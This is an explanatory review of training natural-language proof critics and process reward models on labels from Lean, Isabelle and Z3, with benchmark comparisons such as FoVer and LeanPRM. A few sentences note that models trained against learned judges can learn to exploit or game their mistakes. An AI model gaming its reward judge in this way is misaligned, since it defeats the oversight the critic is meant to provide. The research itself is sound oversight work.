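# Machine-Checked Proofs as Ground Truth for Training Natural-Language Critics

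## What does a proof checker establish, and what does a critic do?

A machine-checked proof is a mathematical proof, written in a formal language, that a computer has verified down to the basic rules of logic. A critic is a language model that reads an argument in ordinary prose and judges whether it holds. Researchers have begun to use machine-checked proofs to train critics. They attach the computer's verdicts on formal proofs to matching arguments in English, then train a critic that reads only the English. This is appealing because no person or model has to judge correctly beforehand which arguments are sound.

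### Proof assistants and the kernel

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively at the level of the foundations of mathematics, which takes too many steps to do by hand. The software that does the checking is called a proof assistant. Examples include Isabelle, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Lean, which is the most popular among mathematicians. Lean's shared library, mathlib, has nearly 300,000 theorems that any new proof can cite. Formal proofs used to take people a lot of work, and the one for the Kepler conjecture on sphere packing took about 20 work-years. AI systems now write them too. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI had produced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

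Stating a theorem in Lean creates a goal. The user then writes tactics, which are commands that close the goal or break it into smaller ones, until no goals remain. The *Tactics* chapter of Theorem Proving in Lean 4 compares tactics to the instructions in an informal proof, such as "apply the previous lemma, and simplify". A formal step is a single tactic or a single intermediate claim.

Tactics can be complicated programs with bugs, so Lean does not rely on them being correct. Each tactic has to produce a proof term, a full record of the reasoning in a much simpler core language. A small component, the kernel, then checks that term. According to Lean's documentation, the kernel does nothing else, so a bug in a tactic does not threaten the soundness of the system. The kernel could still contain a bug, but there is far less code to inspect.

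When the kernel accepts a proof, it establishes that the formal statement follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier theorems in force. The guarantee is only as good as those axioms. Lean's documentation includes a two-line example that declares a false axiom and then proves that 2 equals 5. A user can also write `sorry`, a placeholder that closes a goal without proving it. One command exposes both problems by listing every axiom a theorem depends on. No command can check whether the formal statement means the same thing as its English version, a property called faithfulness. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* treats faithfulness as a separate question from whether the theorem has a valid proof.

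Within those limits, nobody has to trust the person or program that wrote the proof. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) relied on this to settle 22,028,942 possible implications among 4,694 algebraic laws, using proofs from volunteers and automated tools. Human moderators had reviewed contributions to earlier online collaborations, but they could not have reviewed that many statements, so the project required every contribution to be in Lean.

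### A short proof, and the same proof with a false step

The claim "if a natural number k is at most 7, then k + k is at most 14" can be proved in English like this: "k + k is the same as 2k. Since k is at most 7, 2k is at most 2 × 7, which is at most 14." The Lean version below follows a pattern from *Proofs*, a tutorial for programmers.

```lean
theorem double_bound (k : Nat) (h : k ≤ 7) : k + k ≤ 14 := by
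  calc k + k = 2 * k := by omega
    _ ≤ 2 * 7 := by omega
    _ ≤ 14 := by omega
```

Lean accepts this proof. The first line states the theorem and names its assumption `h`. The other three lines match the three parts of the English proof. The underscore stands for the right-hand side of the line before, and `omega` is a tactic that settles linear arithmetic, in which no variable multiplies another.

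Now suppose the author slips and writes 5 for 7 in the middle:

```lean
theorem double_bound (k : Nat) (h : k ≤ 7) : k + k ≤ 14 := by
  calc k + k = 2 * k := by omega
    _ ≤ 2 * 5 := by omega
    _ ≤ 14 := by omega
```

Lean gives an error on the third line because `omega` could not prove the goal, and it reports a possible counterexample with k between 6 and 7. k = 6 is indeed a counterexample, since it is allowed and 2 × 6 is more than 10. The other two steps pass. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) builds on this behaviour. A tactic without an error is locally sound even when the whole proof fails, and Lean's output identifies the earliest tactic that fails. Lean has rejected only this proof of the theorem, which is still true.

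A rejection is much weaker evidence than an acceptance. luisacicolini's *omega tactic in lean* gives the example of two numbers a and b, both above 10, and the claim that a × b + b exceeds 20. The claim is true, but `omega` fails on it, again with a "possible counterexample", because the tactic treats the product a × b as an unknown quantity. Proving the claim requires a different tactic. An error message may therefore mean that the mathematics is false or only that the tactic was a poor choice, and anyone who wants to turn Lean's errors into training labels has to tell the two apart.

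### What a critic produces

A critic has no such machinery, so it has to catch a slip like "since k is at most 7, 2k is at most 2 × 5" by reading. Its output can have three parts. The verdict is its overall judgment that the argument is correct or incorrect. The location is where the argument first goes wrong, which many critics give by labeling every step correct or incorrect. The explanation is the critic's written account of the fault. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) trains a critic on Lean's verdicts. This critic produces all three parts by writing out its reasoning, labeling each step and then giving a verdict.

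A critic can get one part of a critique right and another wrong. For the flawed proof above, it might answer "incorrect", point to the second step, and explain that k could be negative. The verdict and location are right, but the explanation is wrong because k is a natural number and can't be negative.

A proof can also fail without containing a false step to locate. The user studies in *LeanSide* (2026) yielded 137 natural-language proofs, which experts graded by hand. They judged 56 fully correct and found at least one wrong step in 57. The other 24 had only correct steps but were incomplete. A critic that looked for a false step in those 24 would find none, even though they don't prove their theorems.

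A process reward model is a critic that scores each step of a solution, not only its final answer. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), the model estimates the probability that each step is correct, and the solution's score is the product of those probabilities. An outcome reward model gives the whole solution one score and learns only from whether the result was right. Both are learned judges. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) contrasts process reward models with programmatic checks, because a process reward model predicts correctness and a system trained against it can learn to exploit its mistakes. Better labels, such as Lean's verdicts, can make those mistakes rarer, but they do not give the critic Lean's guarantee.

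### Why a proof has no final answer to score

One of the problems that Lightman and colleagues showed to their annotators asks for the numerator of a fraction. The fraction equals 2/5, and its denominator is 7 less than 3 times its numerator. The answer is 14. A program can grade any number of attempts by comparing the last line with 14, so nobody has to read the algebra. This method takes little work and is mostly right, but it is known to pass some solutions that reach 14 through bad reasoning.

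Comparing final answers can't distinguish a valid proof from a worthless one, because the problem already states the conclusion and both attempts end with it. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues write that a proof's correctness lies in whether every step follows from the ones before it. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues wrote that without an easily checked answer, judging a solution amounts to finding its first mistake, and they expected more complex domains to lack such answers. (The incomplete proofs in *LeanSide* fit this rule only if a missing step counts as a mistake.) A critic of proofs therefore needs training data with labels on the steps.

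### Where step labels used to come from

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI produced the first large set of step labels by paying people to mark each step of a model's solutions as positive, negative or neutral. Neutral meant that a step was ambiguous or subtly misleading. Annotators stopped at the first mistake, partly to limit the cost. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. On 234 recent science and mathematics exam questions, a process reward model trained on these labels picked a correct solution out of 100 candidates 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model and 61.3% for a majority vote.

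The obvious weakness was expense. Lightman and colleagues could not afford to test their main decisions about data collection at full scale, so they ran smaller experiments with their largest reward model in place of human labelers. The method also depended, less obviously, on final answers. To make good use of annotators' time, the team mostly showed them solutions that the current reward model rated highly but whose final answer was wrong, since each of these had to contain an error the model had missed. Proofs can't be selected this way because they have no final answer to check.

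Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, removed the annotators. Their method judges a step by what tends to happen after it. A second model, the completer, starts from the step in question and writes N different continuations, each ending in an answer $a_j$. The method compares these with the known correct answer $a^*$ and computes one of two labels:

$$y^{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a_j = a^* \text{ for at least one } j \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\qquad y^{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[a_j = a^*]$$

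If three of eight continuations reach 14, the hard label is 1 and the soft label is 3/8. Wang and colleagues used eight continuations and labeled roughly 440,000 solutions without human help.

These labels record whether a completer reached $a^*$ from a step, not whether the step is correct. A capable completer can recover from a false step, which is then labeled 1, and a weak one can fail after a correct step, which is then labeled 0. The method also requires $a^*$, so it cannot be used for proofs.

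The remaining option was to ask a stronger model to read the solution and label each step. This works for proofs because it needs no final answer, but each label is just another model's opinion. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) notes that superficial cues can sway such judges and that models in training can learn to game them.

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained process reward models on all three kinds of label and tested them on ProcessBench, a benchmark in which a model must name the first wrong step of a solution or conclude that there is none. The ProcessBench F1 score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on sound ones. They also ran a best-of-8 test, in which the reward model chooses one of eight solutions and is scored only on that solution's final answer.

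| Source of labels | Training samples | F1, GSM8K (grade-school problems) | F1, Omni-MATH (much harder) | F1, average of four sets | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 64.9 |
| Model as judge | 860,000 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| Sampled continuations | 860,000 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| Sampled continuations (Math-Shepherd data) | 440,000 | 62.5 | 7.7 | 28.9 | 64.3 |

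The model trained on human labels was best at finding errors, though it had the smallest dataset. The one trained on labels from sampled continuations did adequately on easy problems but very poorly on hard ones. The comparison between the judge and the continuations is the most direct, because both labeled the same solutions. The human labels were for different solutions, so part of their lead may have other causes. The last column nearly reverses the order, though the differences there are small and a plain majority vote, at 66.2, beat every model in the table. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the test, which rewards a right answer even when the reasoning is flawed, so a reward model can do well on it without being good at spotting errors. Even the model trained on human labels correctly located the first error in only about 30% of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions.

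### Why oversight researchers want labels without opinions

Scalable oversight is the study of methods that let people supervise AI work they cannot reliably judge unaided. A critic could help by pointing a non-expert to the one bad step in a long argument. But a critic trained on opinions learns its labelers' beliefs, including the mistaken ones. Human labels are least reliable on the work for which people need help, and a stronger model's labels are useful only to people who already trust that model. A proof assistant avoids both problems. Its verdict does not depend on how fluent the argument is or who wrote it, and it is as reliable on a proof that no annotator could follow as on a simple step such as doubling k. But it can check only formal text, so a person or program has to match each English sentence to the formal step that represents it, and an error in the matching becomes an error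 in the label.

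## Does learning from formal errors help a critic read prose?

A critic can be trained on formal solutions and then tested on prose. This is simpler than training it on English, which requires matching English sentences to formal steps, because each label belongs to exactly the text that the software checked. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call their version of this method FoVer in *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*. If learning from formally checked data makes the critic better at judging prose, the improvement is called formal-to-informal transfer.

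### How FoVer makes its labels

Two small language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, write step-by-step solutions in formal notation. The solutions may contain logical mistakes, but any with invalid syntax are discarded because the checking software cannot read them. Half of the data comes from logic problems, which ask whether a hypothesis follows from a list of facts. Z3, an automatic solver, labels the steps in these solutions. The other half comes from grade-school word problems. Qwen turns each problem and a proposed answer into an Isabelle theorem and tries to prove it, and Isabelle labels the steps of the attempt.

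To check a logic step, FoVer joins the step's premises to the negation of its conclusion. Z3 then looks for a way of assigning true and false to the letters that makes the whole formula true. If there is none, the premises can't hold while the conclusion fails, so the step is valid. Kamoi and colleagues give a small example with the facts A → B, B → C and A, and the hypothesis C. Suppose a model answers:

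- Step 1: from A → B and A, infer B.
- Step 2: from A → B and B, infer C.

Since A → B means the same as ¬A ∨ B ("not A, or B"), the two formulas for Z3 are:

$$\text{Step 1: } (\neg A \lor B) \land A \land \neg B \qquad\qquad \text{Step 2: } (\neg A \lor B) \land B \land \neg C$$

The formula for Step 1 requires A to be true, so the bracket requires B to be true, but ¬B requires B to be false. No assignment satisfies the formula, so Step 1 is labeled "correct". The formula for Step 2 is true when B is true and C is false, so Step 2 is labeled "incorrect". C does follow from the original facts, but Step 2 cites A → B where it needs B → C. The label records whether a step follows from what it cites, which is a stricter test than whether its conclusion is true.

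Isabelle stops at the first error, so FoVer runs it once per step, each time replacing the justification for every other step with `sorry`, Isabelle's placeholder for a missing proof. Each step is therefore checked as if all the others were right. This would not work for arguments that use temporary assumptions, because a bad proof could assume its own hypothesis, restate it and pass each separate check. FoVer therefore leaves out logic problems whose solutions use such assumptions, including proofs by contradiction.

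Because FoVer stays formal, a bad translation of a word problem doesn't make its labels wrong. In one training example, Qwen translated a word problem about ages into a theorem that adds "2010 - 2022 + 2005" to someone's age, which makes no sense. The attempted proof then replaced that expression with 83, and Isabelle rejected the step. The label is correct for the formal text, and the critic is never given the word problem.

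The finished dataset has 40,000 labeled steps, half of them incorrect, with 20,000 from each kind of task. Z3 checks its share in under ten minutes, and Isabelle takes about three seconds per step. Kamoi and colleagues then fine-tuned the same two models to answer "correct" or "incorrect" after each step. The critic's score for a step is the probability it assigns to "correct" when those are the only two options.

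### What changed on prose

The table compares each critic with the same model before fine-tuning. The ProcessBench rows report AUROC, the chance that a critic scores a randomly chosen correct step above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 50 and perfect ranking gives 100. The other rows report final-answer accuracy in a best-of-7 test.

| Test | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
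|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench, GSM8K | 70.0 | 81.2 | 75.5 | 86.6 |
| ProcessBench, Omni-MATH | 63.9 | 76.3 | 73.6 | 84.5 |
| ProcessBench, average of four sets | 67.4 | 77.3 | 75.9 | 85.8 |
| Best-of-7, logic | 48.9 | 50.6 | 54.2 | 56.6 |
| Best-of-7, mathematics | 53.0 | 54.7 | 64.8 | 66.2 |
| Best-of-7, language inference | 47.8 | 55.6 | 58.4 | 58.4 |
| Best-of-7, knowledge questions without mathematics | 56.8 | 54.8 | 58.0 | 60.4 |
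| Best-of-7, three puzzle tasks | 74.0 | 80.0 | 69.7 | 70.7 |

The ProcessBench gains are the best evidence for transfer. Both critics improved by about ten points, and the improvement was statistically significant on all four problem sets. It was just as large on Omni-MATH as on grade-school problems, although the mathematical half of the training data was all at that level.

AUROC is a lenient measure, though, because it only reflects how well a critic ranks steps, whereas the usual ProcessBench F1 score requires the critic to name the first wrong step. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (Chi and Wang, 2026) reports an F1 of only 4.1 for untrained Llama 3.1 8B, which had an AUROC of 67.4 in the FoVer experiments. The comparison is rough because the two teams ran their tests separately. Still, a model can rank steps better than chance and almost never find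 the first error, so the trained critic's AUROC of 77.3 does not show how often it would find that error.

The comparison with the untrained model may also overstate FoVer's benefit. To score a whole solution in one pass, the test fills in "correct" as the answer for every earlier step. An untrained model may tend to continue a run of "correct", while the fine-tuned model has learned from data in which half the answers were "incorrect". Some of the ten-point gain could therefore come from adapting to the format. Fine-tuning a control model on the same format, with labels that require no logic, would show how much.

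In the best-of-7 test, each solution received the score of its weakest step. Average gains on logic and mathematics were between 1.4 and 2.4 points. The larger benchmarks were cut to 250 problems each, so one point on those is two or three problems. Of the twelve comparisons (six benchmarks for each of two models), only one was statistically significant (Llama on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems), and scores fell in three. The average gain was significant for both models on mathematics but for neither on logic.

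On tasks further from the training data, the result depends on the model. Llama improved a lot on language inference, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, and on puzzles about schedules, shuffled objects and sorting words. It got slightly worse on knowledge questions. Qwen's average on language inference did not change, and none of its gains on these tasks was significant. Critics that other teams had trained on mathematics or code did worse. All three such critics built on Qwen, including one trained on the human labels of PRM800K, scored below untrained Qwen on both language inference and the puzzles, a drop that formal training did not cause.

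Kamoi and colleagues also trained Llama on each half of the data separately and tested it on five benchmarks. The average was 75.3 before training, 79.4 with logic alone, 80.4 with theorem proving alone and 80.8 with both, so either half gives most of the benefit. Adding one kind of data did not always help on tests of the same kind. Theorem proving alone raised one logic benchmark from 39.2 to 44.0, but training on both kinds raised it only to 41.2. A random 10,000 steps worked about as well as the full 40,000, which suggests that the training mostly draws out an ability the model already has. The small effect on a stronger model, Qwen 3 4B, is consistent with this. Its average rose only from 86.5 to 87.2, and its score on grade-school problems fell.

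Formal training can also make a critic too strict. One test problem asks for the integer x with 3/5 < x/7 < 7/9. The solution multiplies through to get 189 < 45x < 245, then divides by 45 to get 4.2 < x < 5.44. The exact upper limit is 5.444..., so the last step is not strictly valid for every real number, but x has to be an integer, so the answer is 5 either way. Untrained Llama scored the step 1.00, and the FoVer critic scored it 0.68. Because a solution's score is that of its weakest step, such penalties could give a good solution a low score. Kamoi and colleagues present this as a single case and don't say how common it is.

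### Why would it transfer?

Earlier work found that training language models to write formal logic did little to improve their reasoning in English, unless researchers first translated the logic into English and took steps to limit forgetting. Kamoi and colleagues think critics avoid this problem because they answer "correct" or "incorrect" whether the input is Isabelle code or an English sentence, so the training does not push them toward writing in symbols.

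This plausibly explains why formal training does no harm, but it explains less convincingly why the critic improves, since the output would be just as constant if the labels were random. Something about judging formal steps must also carry over to judging English ones, perhaps a habit of comparing each conclusion with the premises cited for it.

One useful experiment would train one copy of a model to label the steps in a set of formal solutions and another copy to write those steps, then compare the two on prose. If the constant output is what matters, the copy trained to label should do much better. A second experiment would train one critic on the steps in symbols and another on an English translation of the same steps, with the same labels. A large advantage for the English version would mean that the input format matters after all.

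Chi and Wang nearly run half of the translation experiment. They start from a chain of logical steps that a symbolic prover has verified, corrupt one step, and recompute everything after it as if the false conclusion were true. For most types of error, the prover then confirms that the corrupted step does not follow from the steps before it. They then translate the correct and corrupted chains into English and train the critic on them. Training on 20,000 examples raised Llama 3.1 8B from 4.1 to 19.2 F1 on ProcessBench, although the training data contained no mathematics. The gain is real, but 19.2 is still a poor score. They did not train a matching critic on the untranslated symbols, so the result doesn't show whether translation helped.

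*Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) also reports transfer, using about one million labeled steps derived from planning problems in PDDL, a formal language for describing actions and goals. Adding these steps to widely used training sets for process reward models improved both mathematical and non-mathematical reasoning. This result supports the claim that formal data helps when added to ordinary data, which is weaker than FoVer's claim that formal data alone is enough.

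### Does VeriBound explain the transfer?

Rahman and Alsharari (2026), in *VeriBound*, offer a mathematical explanation. They derive an upper limit on the error that a critic trained on formal labels will make on new tasks. Leaving out terms that normally shrink as the training set grows, the limit is:

$$R_{\text{test}} \;\le\; \hat{R}_{\text{train}} + \Delta + D + 2D \cdot L$$

$R_{\text{test}}$ is the expected error on the new tasks and $\hat{R}_{\text{train}}$ is the error on the formal training steps, both on a scale from 0 to 1. $\Delta$ is how often the proof checker's labels are wrong, and $L$ measures how sharply the critic's score changes as its input changes. $D$ is the total variation distance between the training steps and the test steps, which is the largest difference between the two sources in the probability of any set of steps. It is 0 if the sources are identical and 1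 if they never overlap.

For FoVer, $D$ is close to 1 because the set of all steps written in Isabelle or logical notation contains every training step and almost no step of an English solution. The right-hand side is then about 1 or more, so the theorem puts no useful limit on the error, which can't exceed 1 anyway. The bound would be informative if the test steps looked like the training steps, but then there would be no transfer to explain.

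The proof also relies on the assumption that a step has the same correct label in both settings. This assumption fails in the rounding example, where a proof checker would reject a step that a human grader would accept.

The paper's numbers do not support the argument either. Rahman and Alsharari tabulate the limit for values of $D$ from 0.05 to 0.30, but their main text gives no method for measuring $D$. Over that range the tabulated limit rises by 0.084, but it should rise by at least 0.25 because the formula adds $D$ in full. In the row for $D$ = 0.05, the limit on the error is 0.168, but the accuracy is 78.6%, which implies an error of 0.214. The same row lists an "empirical error" of 0.082, and the paper does not reconcile this with the accuracy. VeriBound therefore does not explain FoVer's transfer.

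### Rewarding the reasoner instead

Other researchers use formal checks to train the model that writes the argument, with no critic involved. In PROOF-R1, from *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026), the model receives a logic problem in both English and formal notation. At each step it states its premises, its conclusion and the rule it is using. A solver applies the same kind of test as in FoVer's logic example, and the step earns a reward of 0.1 if the conclusion does not follow, 0.3 if it follows but the rule is wrong or the step makes no progress, and 1.0 if everything passes. Later steps can build only on conclusions that passed. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on logic problems rose from 46.3% to 54.0%, and its score for reasoning that passes the formal checks rose from 9.2 to 23.0. In *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning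 via Structured Formal Intermediaries*, Chen, Zhou and Zhang (2026) are stricter and give the full reward only if every step passes.

In *Pushing the Boundaries of Natural Reasoning*, Cao, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a model to write a formal check after a stretch of prose, run it and read the result before continuing. The reward covers format, tool use and the final answer, but not whether the checks succeeded. A 7B model trained this way averaged 51.9 on six benchmarks, compared with 37.0 for one trained on the same problems in prose alone. However, the better model could run code during the test, so its lead is partly due to the tool.

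All three methods need a reasoner that writes formal or structured text alongside its prose. A critic like FoVer's needs formal text only during training and can then score English arguments from any source. However, it has never trained on a mistake in an English argument. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues address this by training on English proofs paired with Lean.

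## How can Lean label the steps of an English proof?

Translating a finished English proof into Lean is difficult, and the translation may change its meaning. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues avoid translation by having a model write the English and the Lean together, one step at a time. Their method, LeanPRM, runs Lean on the formal half and attaches the results to the English half. The critic trains only on the English half.

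### Writing every step twice

LeanPRM starts from about 17,800 theorem statements in public collections of formal mathematics, mostly NuminaMath-LEAN and Lean-Workbook. For each statement, one call to a Claude model produces a complete proof attempt in numbered steps. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote most of the attempts, and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote an earlier batch. Every step pairs some mathematical prose with the Lean tactic that carries it out. One short example proves that 2t is at most 1 + t² for every real number t. With the English shortened, its steps are:

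| Step | English | Lean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (t − 1)² is a square, so it is at least 0. | `have h1 : (t - 1) ^ 2 ≥ 0 := sq_nonneg (t - 1)` |
| 2 | (t − 1)² expands to t² − 2t + 1. | `have h2 : (t - 1) ^ 2 = t ^ 2 - 2 * t + 1 := by ring` |
| 3 | So t² − 2t + 1 is at least 0. | `rw [h2] at h1` |
| 4 | Rearranging gives 2t ≤ 1 + t². | `linarith [h1]` |

Here `have` states an intermediate fact, `ring` checks an algebraic identity, `rw` replaces one expression with an equal one, and `linarith` finishes the proof with linear arithmetic. Lean accepts all four tactics, so each English step gets the label "correct".

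The prompt's rules keep the English and the Lean aligned. The prose must describe exactly what its tactic does, must not mention Lean, and must read as a complete proof on its own. The model also may not carry out the main argument with a single powerful tactic, because then one Lean result would cover several English claims, and a failure would not show which was wrong.

Pairing English steps with Lean steps can make the English a little odd. One proof about whole numbers opens with a statement that the reasoning will be classical. Few people would write that, but it is included because the matching Lean step is a tactic named `classical`.

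### Why the model gets no feedback

The writing model gets only the theorem and has one attempt. If it also got Lean's error messages, it would repair its mistakes or give up, leaving no flawed proofs for the critic. Chi and Wang get flawed proofs by planting errors in sound ones, but planted errors may differ from those models make when attempting a correct proof. The LeanPRM team always prompts the model for a proof, though the prompt adds that a mathematically wrong attempt is acceptable. Many attempts still fail because the team chose many of the theorems for their difficulty.

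An earlier version of the pipeline did not keep the model blind in this way, and in 55.2% of its flawed proofs, the first bad step contained a phrase that gave away the error, such as "unjustified" or "does not follow". A critic could have done well on those proofs just by looking for such phrases. LeanPRM filters out these proofs, and with the blind procedure the filter removed only 2.3% of the flawed ones.

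The filter works from a list of phrases, so it misses some admissions. One theorem requires, for any bound N, a number n greater than N with a certain divisibility property. The attempted proof uses n = 1. Its fourth step includes an admission that 1 may not exceed N and that this is the weak point of the construction, so a critic can find the error without doing any mathematics.

### From Lean's errors to labels

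After Lean has run, a second model call reviews the theorem, the steps and Lean's output. The reviewing model can't change the English. There are four possible outcomes:

- Lean accepted the proof and the English matches it. LeanPRM labels every step correct.
- Lean rejected the proof because of a mathematical error. The reviewing model names the first failing step. LeanPRM labels the steps before it correct, and labels that step and all later ones incorrect.
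- Lean rejected the proof for a mechanical reason, such as a missing parenthesis or a library theorem whose name has changed. The reviewing model may patch the syntax once, without changing any claim or tactic. LeanPRM keeps the patched proof only if Lean accepts it.
- The theorem is badly posed, the output is malformed, or the English and the Lean describe different mathematics. LeanPRM discards the attempt.

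An attempt that stops before proving the theorem counts as having a mathematical error at its last step. This rule gives an error location to incomplete proofs such as the 24 in *LeanSide*, in which experts found no wrong step.

An "incorrect" label on a step after the first failure doesn't show whether that step is itself wrong. In the attempt with n = 1, the last step is that 1 divides 1, which is true, but it is labeled "incorrect" because an earlier step failed. LeanPRM therefore records only where a flawed proof first fails, while FoVer checks each step as if all the others were right.

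The labels also depend on the reviewing model, which decides whether a failure comes from the mathematics or the code. One attempt proves that if d divides n, then 2^d − 1 divides 2^n − 1. It relies on the fact that x − y divides x^m − y^m, but it names the library theorem in a form the installed library does not accept. The reviewing model treated this as a misapplied theorem, so LeanPRM labeled a sound step incorrect.

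To catch such cases, the reviewing model assigns every failure to one of ten classes. Six describe mathematical faults, such as a missing case or a wrong bound. The other four, including "theorem misapplication", describe problems with the formalization. An audit found that most steps in those four classes were sound, so the team removed all 2,373 proofs whose first failure was in one of them. The audit also found that some of the remaining steps labeled "incorrect" were sound.

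### The finished corpus

The final corpus has 10,634 proofs with 152,005 steps, or about 14 per proof, all labeled without human annotators. Lean and the reviewing model accepted 6,370 of the proofs and found errors in 4,264. The most common first error is an unjustified assumption, meaning a claim that the earlier steps do not support.

NuminaMath supplied 3,978 of the 4,264 flawed proofs, and Lean-Workbook supplied 4,787 of the 6,370 sound ones, so a critic could guess the verdict from the type of problem. To prevent this, the training data repeats the rarer kind of proof within each source until sound and flawed proofs are about equally common. The drawback is that Lean-Workbook has only 284 flawed proofs, so each has to appear about 17 times as often as a sound one.

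LeanPRM-Bench is a test set of 200 theorems, half with a sound proof and half with a flawed one. None of the theorems appears in the training data.

### What the reward encourages

The critic's reward combines a score for its step labels with a score for its verdict:

$$r = 0.7\,R_{\text{step}} + 0.3\,V$$

$V$ is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. The definition of $R_{\text{step}}$ depends on the proof:

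$$R_{\text{step}} = \begin{cases} R_c \times R_i & \text{if the proof contains an error} \\ 1 & \text{if the proof is sound and the critic labels every step correct} \\ 0 & \text{if the proof is sound and the critic flags any step} \end{cases}$$

$R_c$ is the fraction of correct steps that the critic labels as correct, and $R_i$ is the fraction of incorrect steps that it labels as incorrect. If the first step is wrong, the proof has no correct steps and $R_c$ is set to 1. The reward is 0 if the output is malformed, has no reasoning, or gives a verdict that contradicts the step labels. The content of the reasoning does not affect the reward.

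One six-step proof in the corpus goes wrong at step 5, which asserts without justification that an operation called conjugation by y leaves x unchanged. Steps 5 and 6 are therefore incorrect. A critic could earn these rewards:

| Steps flagged | $R_c$ | $R_i$ | $R_{\text{step}}$ | $V$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 6 only | 1 | 1/2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.65 |
| 4, 5 and 6 | 3/4 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.825 |
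| All six | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |
| None | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the proof had been sound, a critic that flagged any step would have scored 0, because it would have received no credit for its step labels and its verdict would have been wrong.

Because the reward multiplies $R_c$ by $R_i$, giving every step the same label earns little or nothing on this proof. A near miss here still earns most of the reward. Flagging one step too early loses less reward than flagging one step too late, because the error comes near the end. The opposite holds when the error comes early. In a ten-step proof that goes wrong at step 2, flagging from step 1 earns 0.30 and flagging from step 3 earns 0.92.

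The formula also discourages vague suspicion. Suppose a critic thinks a proof is flawed with probability $p$, and expects to earn $q$ by flagging it if it is. Accepting the proof earns $1 - p$ on average, and flagging it earns $pq$, so flagging pays only when

$$p > \frac{1}{1+q}$$

A critic that can identify exactly where an error would be has $q = 1$ and should flag the proof once an error is more likely than not. A critic that cannot locate the error could flag every step, which gives $q = 0.30$, but it should do so only if it assigns at least a 77% probability to the proof being flawed. The best policy is therefore to accept a doubtful proof unless the critic can identify roughly where it fails.

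### Three ways to train the same model

The main experiment trains three copies of Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. One is trained on LeanPRM and another on the human labels of PRM800K. The third is trained to solve 19,200 NuminaMath problems, with a reward for correct final answers, to test whether training on solving math problems is enough to make a good critic.

All three copies train with the same reinforcement learning method. For each proof or problem, the model writes eight responses, and training makes the ones with above-average rewards more likely. Each copy receives 500 updates of 64 items each, for a total of 32,000 items. That is about three passes over LeanPRM's training proofs but less than half a pass over the much larger PRM800K.

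Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues then test the models on five benchmarks, each with its own measure:

- **LeanPRM-Bench** counts a proof only if the critic labels every step correctly. Half the proofs are sound, so a critic that accepted everything would score 50.
- **Hard2Verify** has 200 proofs of recent olympiad-level problems by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, had experts label all 1,860 steps, which took over 500 hours. The score here is balanced accuracy, the average of the critic's accuracy on sound proofs and its accuracy on flawed ones. Guessing gives 50.
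- **ProcessBench**, again scored by F1, has 3,400 solutions by open-weight models. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, kept a solution only if three experts agreed on its label.
- **PRMBench** mostly tests errors that a model has inserted into sound solutions from PRM800K. The score is the share of cases in which the critic finds the first error.
- **IMO-GradingBench** has 1,000 solutions to 30 olympiad-level problems. Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, had experts grade each one from 0 to 7. The LeanPRM team asks only whether a solution is fully correct, which is true of about 30%, and again reports balanced accuracy.

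The table gives the results, along with those of four commercial models that received the same instructions but no special training.

| Model | LeanPRM-Bench | Hard2Verify | ProcessBench | PRMBench | IMO-GradingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 48.2 | 37.1 | 74.3 | 42.5 | 53.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained to solve problems | 48.3 | 33.6 | 71.2 | 41.5 | 52.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on PRM800K | 60.3 | 63.1 | 83.0 | 43.3 | 57.0 |
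| Qwen3-4B, trained on LeanPRM | 74.7 | 72.8 | 74.9 | 47.4 | 66.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 71.7 | 83.1 | 84.9 | 48.6 | 80.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 80.3 | 81.0 | 84.5 | 47.6 | 81.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 78.3 | 86.0 | 84.7 | 48.6 | 85.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.3 | 85.5 | 79.8 | 47.1 | 83.2 |

The LeanPRM critic beat the PRM800K critic on four of the five benchmarks, by 4.1 to 14.4 points. On LeanPRM-Bench it labeled about 149 of the 200 proofs perfectly, so it must have located the first error in at least 49 of the 100 flawed ones. The untrained model scored slightly lower than a critic that accepted everything.

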